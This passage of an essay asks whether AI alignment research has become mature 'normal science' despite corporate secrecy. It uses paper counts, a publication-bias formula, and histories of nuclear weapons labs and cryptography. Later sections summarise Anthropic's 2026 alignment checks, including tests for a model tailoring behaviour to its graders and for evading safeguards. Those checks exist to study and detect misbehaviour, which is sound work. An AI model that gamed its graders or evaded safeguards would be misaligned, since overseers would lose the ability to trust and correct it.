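Finke had already warned that a paper on DeepMind's publications page is not equivalent to a post on a company's front page. A LessWrong commenter added that DeepMind publishes a lot of science unrelated to its Gemini models, which lowers the share of its publications that are about safety. The commenter also thought that nobody could work out the true share from public data, because frontier companies rarely publish research that would improve their best models.

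For *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) collected a much larger set of 9,439 papers on generative AI, dating from January 2020 to March 2025, from five companies (the three frontier companies, Meta and Microsoft) and six American universities. They used a keyword search and then a language model to select 1,178 papers on safety and reliability, 383 from the companies and 795 from the universities. The keywords included "privacy", "testing" and "benchmarking", so many of these papers have little to do with alignment.

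Their main source was OpenAlex, a free database of research, which contained no Anthropic papers. They filled the gap from Anthropic's and OpenAI's websites and reused part of Delaney and colleagues' collection, so the two counts are not fully independent. They also left out system cards, which companies publish with their models to describe tests and safeguards.

One gap in the dataset used by Strauss and colleagues is large enough to change the results. OpenAI's 2022 paper on training language models to follow instructions with human feedback had about 13,000 citations by the time of the study, but the dataset contained only an earlier version with no citation data. Strauss and colleagues credited OpenAI with 17,709 citations for all its work on generative AI, so this one paper would have raised the total by nearly three-quarters.

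Strauss and colleagues also found that published output fell between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind. They suggested DeepMind's stricter vetting, reported by the Financial Times, as a possible explanation. But output also fell noticeably at Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley and the University of Washington, which were not selling chatbots, so some of the decline probably has another cause, perhaps a delay before papers reach the database.

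### Papers at the big conferences

Conference proceedings are a tidier source because they list every paper a conference accepted. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* used a language model to read the titles and abstracts of all 55,794 papers that three leading machine learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS) accepted from 2019 until shortly before NeurIPS 2026. The model classed 2,328 of them, or 4.2 per cent, as AI safety. The yearly number rose from nine in 2019 to 999 in 2026, and the share from 0.3 to 8.3 per cent.

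Interpretability was the largest topic, with 657 papers, followed by alignment training with 457. Only nine papers were about control and five about model organisms. Five is surprisingly few for a method that Anthropic's alignment team uses openly. The count may be low partly because each paper could have only one topic. A study that trained a deceptive model in order to study deception might have been counted among the 34 papers on scheming and deception.

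The tracker's creators give a more general reason, which is that it covers no workshop papers, preprints, reports or blog posts, and these make up a large part of safety research. They present their results as a study of how safety fits into machine learning research, not of the whole safety field. Finding five papers in 2,328 therefore shows that model organisms are rare in conference proceedings, but gives very little indication of how many researchers use them.

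The ranking of organisations also depends on the counting rule. When the tracker credits each paper to the organisation that led it, the MATS programme comes first with 48 papers, followed by the Montreal institute Mila with 46 and Google DeepMind with 42. When it counts every paper with at least one author from an organisation, DeepMind has 107, OpenAI 74 and Anthropic 51. Company researchers often contribute to work that outsiders lead, so the first rule makes the companies look much less involved.

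Two wider studies suggest that industry's share of conference papers has shrunk. Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, used a language model to analyse 56,800 papers from five conferences between 2014 and 2024. The share of experimental papers with at least one industry author peaked between 2018 and 2021 and has fallen notably since. The method seems reliable, as it got the affiliation right about 96 per cent of the time on 160 papers that the researchers also labelled by hand. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) looked at funding instead of employment and found that the percentage of industry-funded papers had declined by 14 per cent since 2020.

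The five conferences published 6,616 papers in 2021 and 12,026 in 2024, so industry's share could have fallen by 45 per cent in those three years without companies publishing any fewer papers there. "Industry" also includes many firms that have never trained a frontier model, and both studies cover all kinds of AI research. The studies are consistent with growing secrecy at the frontier companies but are weak evidence for it.

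Coakley and colleagues also found that from 2018 onwards, papers with industry authors tended to document their code, data and experimental set-up more fully than purely academic papers, although over the whole period the difference could have been due to chance. They suggest that the industry papers still appearing may be essentially academic research by people with academic training, and that companies may release code once it no longer gives them an advantage. If they are right, company papers could look more and more open even as companies stopped publishing the work closest to their products.

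### A formula for the publication filter

Suppose that a share s of a company's research is about safety. The company publishes a fraction p of its safety work and a fraction q of everything else. Published safety work is then sp of all its research, and other published work is (1 − s)q. The share of safety in what outsiders see is:

observed share = sp / (sp + (1 − s)q)

Suppose a company has 1,000 projects, of which 100 are about safety, and it publishes 60 per cent of the safety projects and 10 per cent of the others. These numbers are illustrative, as no company has released real ones. Outsiders see 60 safety papers and 90 others, so they conclude that 40 per cent of the company's research is about safety. The true figure is 10 per cent, and the difference comes entirely from the unequal publication rates.

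The formula is simpler in terms of odds, since the observed odds are the true odds multiplied by p/q. In the example, the true odds are 1 to 9 and p/q is six, so the observed odds are 6 to 9, or a share of 40 per cent. Only the ratio matters, so a far more secretive company that published 6 per cent of its safety work and 1 per cent of the rest would also appear to spend 40 per cent of its effort on safety.

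The table shows what outsiders would see at different publication rates if the true share were always 10 per cent. These rates are illustrative too.

| Safety work published (p) | Other work published (q) | Safety share that outsiders see |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10% | 40% |
| 60% | 30% | 18% |
| 60% | 60% | 10% |
| 30% | 60% | 5% |

The top two rows also show how a trend can mislead. If a company went from publishing 30 per cent of its other research to publishing 10 per cent, safety's share of its published papers would rise from 18 to 40 per cent. The company would seem to have more than doubled its commitment to safety without starting any new safety projects.

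We can apply the formula in reverse to real data, but we have to guess p/q. Strauss and colleagues divided the credit for each paper among its authors' institutions and found that safety and reliability made up about 16 per cent of the companies' papers on generative AI, against 12 per cent at the universities. If the companies published safety work six times as readily as other work, the true share would be about 3 per cent. If they published it half as readily, the true share would be about 28 per cent. So safety might make up a much smaller proportion of the companies' research than of the universities', or more than twice as large a proportion.

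The ratio p/q is probably above one at Anthropic, going by Carlini's account of what it publishes, and the LessWrong commenter's remark suggests the same for frontier companies in general. This makes high guesses for the true share less plausible, but it doesn't show whether the ratio is nearer to two or to twenty.

A counter can also miss published papers. If a company publishes 60 per cent of its safety work and the counter finds only half of those papers, the effective value of p is 30 per cent. In the company with 1,000 projects, a counter who missed half the safety papers but found all the others would report a safety share of 25 per cent. That is closer to the truth than 40 per cent, but only because two errors partly cancelled.

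The same reasoning applies to topics within safety research. Delaney and colleagues thought that companies could publish mechanistic interpretability research without much trouble, but that some research on robustness (keeping models reliable on unusual or hostile inputs) could help attackers. They counted 19 papers on interpretability and ten on robustness. If companies were half as likely to publish robustness work as interpretability work, they were doing about the same amount of each.

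This matters because Delaney and colleagues wanted to help governments and philanthropists find neglected topics. A funder who relied on the paper counts alone might pay for work that a company had already finished. Delaney and colleagues tried to correct for this by asking how far reputation, regulation and the usefulness of its products gave a company reason to study each topic. The correction is sensible, but incentives are only an indirect guide to what people are working on.

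The formula also gives a short note the same weight as a year's work by a large team. Stein-Perlman hoped to improve on this by having safety researchers score the companies' papers for quality, but *List of AI safety papers from companies, 2023–2024* records that he gave up, largely because he expected to have trouble finding scorers.

### How far the true level of agreement could be from the visible one

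How much of the research is about safety is a different question from how much of it follows shared methods, and the second is closer to what Kuhn cared about. Let h be the fraction of all alignment work that is hidden from outsiders. Let a be the fraction of visible work that uses some standard method, and x the fraction of hidden work that uses it. The true fraction is:

true fraction = (1 − h)a + hx

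Outsiders can measure a, but they know only that x lies between zero and one. The true fraction therefore lies between (1 − h)a, if no hidden work uses the method, and (1 − h)a + h, if all of it does.

Suppose, for illustration, that half of all alignment work is hidden and that 40 per cent of the visible work uses the method. The share of all alignment work that uses it is then between 20 and 70 per cent, depending on how much of the hidden work does. The method would look like the normal way to work at 70 per cent, but not at 20 per cent.

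The width of the range is always h, so reading 2,000 papers instead of 200 improves the estimate of a but does not narrow the range. When half the work is hidden, readers cannot tell from public papers whether most researchers use the method. The true fraction could be as low as 50 per cent if every visible project used it, and as high as 50 per cent if none did.

Public papers are much more informative when less research is secret. With only 20 per cent of projects hidden, outsiders could be sure that most projects used the method if more than 62.5 per cent of the visible ones did, and could rule that out if fewer than 37.5 per cent did.

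The hidden share, h, is lower for the whole field than for the companies, as long as people elsewhere publish more. Suppose, for illustration, that companies do half of all alignment research and hide 60 per cent of it, while everyone else publishes everything. Then h is 30 per cent for the field, and a method that appears in 40 per cent of visible work could appear in 28 to 58 per cent of all work. For the frontier companies alone, h is 60 per cent and the range is 16 to 76 per cent.

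Evidence about x would also narrow the range. If good testimony showed that between 30 and 60 per cent of hidden projects used the method, the range would shrink from 20 to 70 per cent to between 35 and 50 per cent. Such testimony could come from interviews about internal evaluations, the tests that companies build and run for their own decisions. A few honest descriptions of unpublished work could therefore be more useful than another thousand abstracts.

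These bounds depend on what counts as using the method, and people often disagree about that. Conmy complained that Delaney and colleagues' largest category, human feedback, included nearly any paper that mentioned aligning a model after its initial training. A narrower definition would have made the field look less united without any change in the research. Sharing a tool is also a much weaker form of agreement than sharing a standard for when a problem is solved.

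### When the record understates maturity and when it overstates it

The true level of agreement minus the visible level is h(a − x), where h is the share of projects that are hidden, a is the share of hidden projects that use the standard method, and x is the share of visible projects that use it. Visible work therefore understates agreement when hidden projects use the method more often than visible ones, and overstates it when they use it less. In the illustrative case, half of all projects are hidden and 40 per cent of visible ones use the method. If 80 per cent of hidden projects also use it, the true level is 60 per cent, and outsiders underestimate it by 20 percentage points. If only 10 per cent do, the true level is 25 per cent, and outsiders overestimate it by 15 points.

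If counts of published papers underestimate how much normal science alignment has, the most likely cause is that routine work often isn't written up. Conferences add to the bias because their reviewers tend to want something new, which a replication or a standard test applied to one more model rarely offers. Someone who reads only conference papers will see many new methods, even if most researchers spend their days using old ones.

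Unpublished failures have the opposite effect. Suppose that teams at several companies try an alignment method 20 times and it works ten times. They publish 80 per cent of the successes and 20 per cent of the failures, so outsiders read about eight successes and two failures. The method seems to work 80 per cent of the time when it works only half the time. This is the filter formula with successes in place of safety research. Outsiders might conclude that the field has a reliable solution while insiders are still arguing about whether it works.

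Hidden disagreement would also make the field look more mature than it is. If researchers inside a company have three competing explanations for a model's behaviour and publish only the one their managers prefer, readers will see a consensus that doesn't exist.

Counts of published papers sometimes miss failures that companies have made public. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* lists a progress update in which DeepMind's interpretability team reported negative results for sparse autoencoders, a tool for splitting a model's internal activity into separate features, and said it was giving them lower priority. A count limited to formal papers could easily leave out an update like this, which would make the method look more successful than DeepMind's researchers had publicly said it was.

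If most unpublished projects are routine, as accounts from company staff suggest, the public record is likely to understate how many researchers use the same few methods. It could also overstate how well those methods work if companies have suppressed even a few failures.

### Questions that counts still answer well

Safety research in mainstream machine learning has grown a great deal, and secrecy at frontier companies cannot explain that growth. The tracker's creators could check the full text of 954 of the safety papers from 2026, and only 150 had a detectable link to a known safety organisation or funder. The other 804 had none, compared with four papers in 2019. The creators estimate that the check misses about a tenth of links, which is far too few to explain the increase.

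Counts also show who publishes, which helps people choose where to study or find co-authors who will be allowed to publish. ETO is a research group at Georgetown University, and its *Still a drop in the bucket* reports that Google, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford produce the most articles related to AI safety. Carnegie Mellon ranks first when only highly cited articles count. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (2025) covers research on the large general models behind most current AI products, known as foundation models. It attributes 4,851 papers to 611 academic institutions and 1,425 to 163 industrial ones, although Google and Microsoft each published more than any university.

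Unpublished work hardly matters for questions about the language of published papers. *Whose Safety?* (2026) uses 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025 to examine, among other things, whether authors describe harm to people in the vocabulary of safety or of ethics. Three-quarters of the papers come from machine learning conferences and only 2.5 per cent from conferences on ethics and society. This imbalance would matter for a claim about all research on AI harms, but much less for a comparison between conferences.

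Citations are a reasonable measure of influence on the published literature. Strauss and colleagues found that company papers on generative AI averaged 78 citations each, while university papers averaged 22. Companies citing one another may explain some of this lead, but far from all of it. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* found that industry-funded papers cite other industry-funded work disproportionately often, with an excess of only about 2 per cent.

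Comparisons over time or between companies can be valid even when the absolute levels are wrong, provided p/q stays the same. If two companies both publish safety research three times as readily as other research, the one with the higher observed share does devote more of its research to safety. Finke's comparison did not meet this condition because the three companies used different outlets for different kinds of work. A count that followed one team through all its outlets, including its blog, would be more likely to meet it.

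Public counts are also the right evidence for what outsiders can learn from one another. A doctoral student without a job at a frontier company has to find exemplars in papers, posts and released code. If those contain few worked cases that everyone uses, public alignment research lacks shared exemplars, whatever the companies have internally.

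## Whether a science can mature in secret

Anyone who suspects that companies have a hidden paradigm assumes that research can become normal science while most experts can't see it. Some theorists of science would reject that assumption because they think science needs criticism from everyone competent to give it. In their view, people who work in secret are practising a craft at best. If they are right, the companies' unpublished research could contain a lot of useful know-how but not a mature science.

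### The argument from publicity

The argument runs as follows:

1. Research is scientific only if every competent person is free to criticise it.
2. Secrecy stops some competent people from criticising it.
3. So secret research is not science, although it may be a skilled craft.

People who argue that science must be open usually cite the sociologist Robert Merton. *The Normative Structure of Science* (Merton, 1942) describes four norms that scientists feel bound by. One is the common ownership of findings, under which a discoverer earns recognition but no right to control how others use the discovery. Merton called secrecy the antithesis of this norm. Another norm is organised scepticism, which means withholding judgement and checking beliefs against evidence and logic. He thought fraud was rare in science because fellow experts check the results, and he saw no good evidence that scientists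 are unusually honest.

The physicist John Ziman went further and made being public part of the definition of science. Kabadayı, in *John M. Ziman’da “Kamusal Bilgi” ya da “Bilim”*, a Turkish study of his work, explains that Ziman thought competent and disinterested people must criticise and test a published claim, and nearly all of them must end up convinced. Ziman did not think publication alone was enough, since anyone with money can print a hypothesis. He thought Robinson Crusoe could perhaps have had technology, art or religion on his island, but not science.

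If science is public by definition, the argument works but settles little, because a defender of secret laboratories could give up the word "science" and ask whether the staff learn from the same solved problems and agree on when somebody has solved a new one. Those are Kuhn's tests, and in his 1969 Postscript he put a typical specialist community at around a hundred people, sometimes far fewer. Its members have to criticise one another, but Kuhn did not require them to take criticism from everybody.

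The argument is more interesting as a causal claim that errors survive and fields stall when outsiders can't criticise the work. This is also closer to what Merton wrote. He pointed out that science had grown under kings and tsars as well as in democracies, and his question was one of degree, about which kind of society allows it to develop most fully.

Merton's example of a secretive scientist was Henry Cavendish. In the early 1770s, Cavendish showed by experiment that electrical force follows an inverse square law, over a decade before Coulomb, but he didn't publish the result. James Clerk Maxwell published it a century later. It would be odd to call Cavendish's measurement a mere craft, but it did almost nothing for the study of electricity because other researchers could not build on it.

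Even open science cannot meet the demand for criticism from *every* competent person. One of Ziman's own cases is Alfred Wegener's theory that the continents have moved, which most leading geologists rejected for about half a century. According to Kabadayı, they relied on a famous mathematician's calculation that the Earth's crust was too rigid for continents to move. Wegener's evidence was public, and Ziman thought that a serious effort could have found much more decades earlier. Geologists were free to criticise the consensus, but few did.

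Secrecy can also be temporary. After the discovery of plutonium in December 1940, Glenn Seaborg's team sent two letters about it to the *Physical Review*, but the details stayed out of print until after the war, as a book review in Inference (2021) recounts. By then a plutonium bomb had destroyed Nagasaki, which shows that the physicists had reliable knowledge of plutonium before their colleagues elsewhere could check it.

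### Laboratories with their own literature

The American nuclear weapons laboratories are the best test of the argument, because thousands of scientists worked there in secret for decades. *Secret Science* (Westwick, 2000) describes how scientists in the national laboratories accepted secrecy as a practical and patriotic adjustment to the Cold War. They built a classified community with its own conferences, publications and interlocking committees. This community therefore had several of the outward signs that Kuhn associated with a mature science, but only people with a security clearance could see them.

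In 2013 the US intelligence agencies started a classified, peer-reviewed journal on cybersecurity (Federation of American Scientists, *A Forum for Classified Research on Cybersecurity*). According to a budget document, people doing secret research on the subject had previously had no widely recognised, high-quality place to publish it. So a government can organise peer review in secret, but a large secret field can also go without it for a long time.

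In *Removing Knowledge* (2004), the historian of physics Peter Galison estimated that there is five to ten times as much classified material as open literature in libraries. In 2001, US officials classified about 33 million items. At roughly ten pages each, that makes 330 million pages, compared with the 60 million or so that Harvard's libraries added that year. Galison warned that experts' estimates differ enormously. Most of the pages can't be research, since they include military plans and intelligence, and a document that cites classified information becomes classified too. The figures show that a closed world can be very large, but we also need to know what its scientists did day to day.

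MacKenzie and Spinardi's 1995 study, reprinted in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996), is the most useful one on this question. The two sociologists interviewed nearly fifty current and retired members of the weapons laboratories, without a security clearance and without asking about particular weapons. They use Kuhn's term "normal science" for the established physics that the designers relied on and nobody there thought worth debating.

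The designers had to work out what that physics implied for a particular bomb. They predicted how a design would explode using computer programs of 100,000 to a million lines, which they called codes. Then they compared the prediction with the result of a nuclear test and adjusted the code. Nobody used a new code until it could reproduce the results of earlier tests. A prediction was "pretty good" if the energy released was within 25 per cent of it. By the 1980s some of the staff found the work routine and even dull.

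This looks a lot like Kuhn's puzzle-solving. The designers had a theory they didn't question and a stock of past cases, and they roughly agreed on what counted as success. Every design also went through extensive peer review before production. One designer guessed that about one proposal in twenty ever reached a nuclear test, and he had seen colleagues cry over how others received their ideas.

### Craft knowledge

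One could still call weapons design a craft, and several designers told MacKenzie and Spinardi that it was more of an art than a science. New physicists learned mostly by working alongside senior designers, and they took about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained. One designer tried to put everything he knew into a classified textbook and found that he couldn't.

The skill included knowing which results of a code to trust and deciding whether small flaws mattered. In the late 1980s, designers at the Livermore laboratory in California handled 150 to 200 queries a month for each weapon system about nicks and scratches on components.

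We should discount some of this testimony, because the laboratories were resisting a ban on nuclear tests and it suited them to say that only experienced designers with live tests could keep the weapons reliable. MacKenzie and Spinardi therefore looked for evidence that did not depend on the designers' own accounts. If written knowledge were enough, a country that obtained good documents should have been able to copy a bomb quickly.

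Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave the Soviet Union a detailed diagram and description of the first American plutonium bomb. Soviet scientists still had to repeat most of the calculations and experiments, and they took four years to build the bomb, slightly longer than the Americans had needed to invent it. Britain had more than twenty people who had worked at Los Alamos, some in central roles. Its scientists took five years to build what they had intended as a copy, and they changed the design along the way. Shortages of staff and nuclear material explain part of the delay, but much of it came from practical problems, such as casting explosives that kept shrinking unevenly in their moulds.

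The Americans themselves had underestimated the scale of this kind of work. In 1942 Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon run Los Alamos, thought that about six people could solve the theoretical problems of the bomb. The first plans for the laboratory allowed for a few dozen scientists. Less than three years later, its technical staff numbered around 3,000.

Weapons design depended heavily on tacit knowledge, but so does open science. In Kuhn's account, students could not use Newton's second law until they had worked through examples of it. Kabadayı notes that Ziman himself described research as a practical art that doctoral students learn by imitating their supervisors. Physicists also learn by apprenticeship, so learning that way does not make a subject a mere craft.

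Secrecy makes tacit knowledge more fragile. MacKenzie and Spinardi argue that skills can die out if nobody passes them on in person, and that a later generation might have to reinvent them. Few people get the chance to learn a secret skill, so a few retirements can do a lot of damage.

The Livermore laboratory also tested how much outsiders could work out for themselves. In the 1960s, it asked three young physicists who knew nothing about weapons to design a bomb using only unclassified sources (Nautilus, *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb*). They produced a credible design on paper, but the British experience suggests that this was the easier part. Outsiders who study a secret field may get its principles right and still badly underestimate how much routine work insiders do.

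### How good was the criticism?

A young designer at one of the weapons laboratories, whom Debra Rosenthal interviewed for a 1990 book, complained that there was no peer review and "no jury", and that people could do very bad technical work without anyone knowing. He thought his colleagues mistook the physics of 1955 for the state of the art. His remarks appear in *Working with Secrets*, a collection of quotations published by LASG, a disarmament group near Los Alamos.

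Rosenthal called him disgruntled, and he was describing his own group. But he and the designers who described intensive review could both have been right, because reviewers can examine every detail of a design and still miss a mistake they all learned from the same teachers.

A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose that a share b of all errors depends on assumptions that every insider accepts, so no insider will catch them. Each reviewer has an independent chance c of catching any other error. After n insiders have reviewed the work, the share of errors that survive is:

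surviving share = b + (1 − b)(1 − c)ⁿ

If b is 10 per cent, c is 20 per cent and there are 20 reviewers, about 11 per cent of errors survive. Adding a hundred more insiders would only reduce this to 10 per cent. Adding five outsiders instead, who have the same 20 per cent chance of catching any error but don't share the insiders' assumptions, would reduce it to below 4 per cent. The numbers are invented, and real outsiders would miss some things that insiders notice. Still, the model suggests that the argument from publicity sets too high a standard. A field can manage without criticism from all competent people if it has a few critics who were trained differently and can see the details.

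The US government did provide some critics of this kind. Livermore opened in 1952 as a second weapons laboratory, and its cleared staff could read the records of Los Alamos. The two laboratories got on badly, and a rival with access is good at noticing failures. Livermore's first test failed in 1953, with an explosion too weak to destroy the tower that held the bomb. According to MacKenzie and Spinardi, Livermore staff tried to pull the tower down with a jeep, but photographers from Los Alamos got there first.

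Forty years later the energy secretary, Hazel O'Leary, had to consider whether the laboratories needed more nuclear tests. She invited their directors to make the case for testing. To their consternation, she also invited three physicists who favoured a test ban, including one from Livermore, and watched the two sides argue. The Institute for Advanced Study's *How Do You Know a Nuclear Weapon Works If You Can't Test It?* describes the two-day meeting. Three critics are far fewer than all competent people, but these three understood the subject and had no wish to agree with the directors.

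Galison argues that secret projects often escaped such scrutiny, and that the government spent billions of dollars on work that could not have survived open, international review. His main examples are a nuclear-powered aeroplane and the X-ray laser, a proposed weapon powered by a nuclear explosion. He thinks both rested on doomed assumptions about science and technology.

The charge is plausible, but Galison doesn't compare secret projects with open ones, and open projects can also waste billions. He notes that the United States led the world in several fields it had chosen to open up, including computing and transistors. But these fields also had large civilian markets, which might explain their success just as well. Secret work also sometimes produced excellent science by accident. For example, gamma-ray bursts were first detected by satellites built to watch for illegal nuclear tests.

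### Three generations of weapons designers

In his 2005 essay *A Pedagogy of Diminishing Returns*, the anthropologist Hugh Gusterson, who spent years studying Livermore, describes three generations of weapons scientists. The first invented the atomic and hydrogen bombs. The second learned as apprentices and refined the designs through repeated tests. The third arrived around the time the United States stopped testing in 1992 and had to learn from simulations and old data. The work became increasingly elaborate but produced less and less that was new, a process Gusterson calls "involution."

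The second generation's work is good evidence that a secret field can reach normal science. It's harder to say whether secrecy caused the later decline, because open fields run out of good problems too. The designers also lost their main way of finding out whether they were right when a political decision ended testing.

But the field had begun to shrink before testing stopped. One of MacKenzie and Spinardi's interviewees said that the country had about eighty good designers at the peak, around 1976, and about fifty by the late 1980s. Secrecy may have made the shrinkage worse. Scientists told Rosenthal that they couldn't list classified projects on a public CV, and that leaving got harder the longer they stayed. When an open field declines, its members can take their methods to neighbouring subjects and newcomers can bring in fresh problems, but there were fewer chances for either in weapons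 design.

Isolation can also divide a field. *Security and the shaping of identity for nuclear specialists* (Johnston, 2011) finds that separate, secretive national laboratories developed regional variants of reactor technology. Some of that variety may have been useful, since nobody knew at the start which reactor would work best. But it also suggests that each site in a closed community can have settled routines that the rest of the field doesn't share.

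### Cryptography inside and outside the agencies

The weapons designers had almost no competitors working in the open, so we can't easily tell how they would have done without secrecy. Cryptography is a better comparison because some researchers worked in secret and others in the open on the same problems.

In 1970 James Ellis, who worked for the British intelligence agency GCHQ, realised that two people could communicate securely without first agreeing on a secret key. His colleague Clifford Cocks, who had recently studied number theory at university, found a practical method in 1973, and another colleague, Malcolm Williamson, soon found a second. Academic researchers in the United States independently published both methods between 1976 and 1978. GCHQ didn't acknowledge its own work until 1997.

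A closed group had therefore made one of the most important discoveries in cryptography several years before anyone else. But GCHQ did little with it at the time. Researchers working in the open turned public-key cryptography into a large field with its own textbooks, standard problems and well-known attacks, and internet commerce came to depend on it. Secrecy was probably not the only reason GCHQ did less, since it had few customers and computing was expensive in the early 1970s. Still, thousands of people who might have found uses for the discovery had never heard of it.

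A second case is DES, a cipher that IBM designed and the US government adopted as a standard in 1977. The National Security Agency (NSA) was involved in the design, and many outsiders suspected that it had secretly weakened the cipher's core tables. Around 1990, Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published differential cryptanalysis, a way to attack ciphers by tracking how small changes in the input affect the output. DES resisted it remarkably well. Don Coppersmith, one of the IBM designers, later explained that they had known about the attack by 1974, built the tables to withstand it, and kept quiet at the NSA's request.

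The closed group was about sixteen years ahead, and outsiders had mistaken a strength for a weakness. But in 1993 Mitsuru Matsui published linear cryptanalysis, a different attack that the designers had apparently not thought of and that the tables resisted much less well. A secret community can be far ahead on one technique and miss another that an open community finds.

Another NSA secret puzzled outsiders for even longer. The agency had supplied the "seed" numbers behind the elliptic curves in a US standard adopted in 2000 without explaining where they came from, and some people suspected a backdoor. An NSA employee remembered that the seeds came from a joke phrase, so searchers spent years trying to guess it. *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (October 2026) announced that one of Anthropic's internal models had discovered, in under half an hour, that the seeds came from an ordinary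 random number generator started from the clock. Filippo Valsorda, who had offered a bounty for the answer three years earlier, reported in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* (October 2026) that he had reproduced the result. The finding doesn't rule out a backdoor, but it makes one much less plausible.

The answer was more ordinary than either the suspicion or the employee's story. This is a reason to be careful with theories about what companies are hiding and with what their former employees remember, but not to assume that every secret is harmless. In 2007 two Microsoft researchers warned that Dual EC, another generator promoted by the NSA, could contain a backdoor. Leaked documents reported in 2013 strongly suggested that they were right, and the US standards agency withdrew Dual EC.

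### Secrets between competitors

All these closed communities belonged to governments, and companies keep secrets for different reasons. But Arvin Quist, a classification expert at the Oak Ridge laboratory, thought the two kinds of secrecy were so similar that trade secret law could provide a foundation for state secrecy. According to Galison, both require that the information really be secret, that only people who need it have it, and that it give its owner an advantage over rivals. Quist's favourite example of a trade secret was the recipe for Coca-Cola, which only two executives are said to know.

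The comparison leaves out that a government owns all of its laboratories, so it can order one to open its files to another or give a critic clearance. Competing companies, such as Coca-Cola and Pepsi, have no common owner who could do this. They can agree to share, but each has a reason to hold back whatever is most valuable.

Sandhaus and colleagues interviewed twelve employees working on self-driving cars, where lives are at stake. The employees were wary of sharing crash data with rivals, and they found sharing difficult even within a single company. The data sets were expensive to build and contained much of what a team knew about making cars safer, so decisions about who could use them became political. Twelve interviews are too few to show how common this is, but they give us reason not to treat a company as a single research community.

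Withholding this kind of data does the most harm when the important failures are rare. Suppose that a certain type of crash happens once in every 100 million miles on average, and that five companies each drive 40 million miles. Each company has about a one in three chance of seeing the crash. If they pooled their records, they would have about an 86 per cent chance of having at least one case to study. Without pooling, a company could have a good routine for studying crashes and still have no record of this one. These figures are invented, but the same reasoning applies to any rare failure.

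### What closed communities need

The weapons designers worked in secret and had shared cases, routine methods and accepted standards for decades, so the argument from publicity doesn't prove that secret work can't become normal science. But the designers had several advantages that secrecy does not provide.

A few dozen designers, each with up to ten years of training, were enough to keep the tacit knowledge alive. A large company can do the same on its own if its staff stay long enough and its teams share their results. Rival companies can't do it jointly unless their staff learn from the same solved problems.

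The designers also had tests with results that were hard to dispute. MacKenzie and Spinardi point out that a nuclear test didn't always show which model was right, since several could often explain the same result. But if a bomb failed to explode, even the most senior designer couldn't claim that it had worked. Codebreakers have a similar advantage, because an attack on a cipher either recovers the message or doesn't. Companies get a clear answer when a product fails in front of customers. The answer is less clear when the failure is rare or hard to recognise, or when the company wrote the test itself, as is often the case in alignment research.

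Contact with open science helped too. The weapons codes depended on published physics, and Cocks brought his number theory from university. The young designer's complaint about the physics of 1955 suggests what can happen when this contact weakens. Rival companies are fairly well placed to keep it, since they hire from universities and can read everything academics publish. An agency or a company can benefit from open science without contributing much to it, at least as long as other people keep publishing.

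Rival companies most clearly lack well-informed critics who want to find mistakes. Livermore and Los Alamos could read each other's records, and O'Leary could bring opponents of testing together with the laboratory directors. A company's own staff know the details, but they share an employer and many assumptions. Competitors are eager to find mistakes but can't see the files. Outside evaluators could fill the gap if they had enough access and were free to publish their findings, or at least share them with other experts.

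Companies have one advantage over the old weapons programmes because their employees can change jobs. Governments tried to stop weapons scientists from moving between countries, and the Soviet designers had to work from Fuchs's documents. Under the trade secret rules that Galison quotes, former employees can take their general skills and memory to a competitor, provided they leave confidential details behind. Tacit knowledge can spread between rivals this way even when documents don't. But new employees can't bring their old employer's test results, so their colleagues may learn a method without being able to check how often it failed.

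## Whether companies already share a hidden paradigm

The weapons laboratories reached something like normal science in secret, so the frontier companies could have done the same. Anyone who thinks they have needs an argument along these lines:

1. The companies solve safety problems by routine.
2. The routines rest on exemplars that the people doing the work accept.
3. The companies share these exemplars.
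4. Outsiders cannot see them.
5. So the companies share a paradigm that outsiders cannot see.

The conclusion needs all four premises. If the routines aren't based on accepted exemplars, the companies have procedures but no paradigm. If each company has its own exemplars, there are several paradigms. If outsiders can read about the exemplars, the paradigm isn't hidden, and people who call alignment pre-paradigmatic have overlooked it.

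### How Anthropic prepares a new model

Anthropic's documents from 2026 describe its work on new models in enough detail to check whether the work follows a routine. It starts from a written specification called Claude's constitution, which explains how Claude should behave and why. Staff train the model on a large mixture of internet text, private data sets and material written by other models, then train it further to bring its behaviour into line with the constitution. According to *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), this further training uses documents and stories about well-behaved AI systems, sample conversations with good answers to hard questions, and reinforcement learning, in which the model receives rewards for doing tasks well.

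Staff save copies of the model during training and test them, along with a "helpful-only" version that has no safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with stricter and looser safeguards, lists the alignment checks. Staff looked through the training data for signs that the model was tailoring its behaviour to its graders. They also monitored it during pilot use, ran an automated audit of its behaviour, tested its honesty, examined its internal activity and measured how well it could evade safeguards. In the audit it did slightly worse than Claude Opus 5 and better than two other recent models. Outside evaluators such as METR ran some of the tests, but Anthropic ran most itself.

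The sequence is much the same from one model to the next. In April, Anthropic published a similar set of assessments for Claude Mythos Preview and decided not to release that model to the general public. In July, it used its automated audit to judge Opus 5 its best-aligned model so far. By November the format was so familiar that the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz focused on what was new. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) has a section titled "The Usual Model Training Summary".

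Researchers also have a routine for repairing a model that misbehaves, which Kutasov and colleagues call a standard process. They guess at the root cause and run experiments to test the guess. They look for a fix that also works on a test unlike anything in the training data, then apply it to a full-scale training run and watch for side effects.

Anthropic, at least, solves safety problems by routine, but that routine need not come from scientific agreement. Anthropic assesses its models partly to comply with a California law on frontier AI and a European code of practice, and rules like these can produce the same headings in every report whether or not anyone agrees on the science.

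### Tests that outsiders rarely see

Two interview studies support the idea that much of this work is invisible to outsiders. Both are about benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with a rule for scoring answers.

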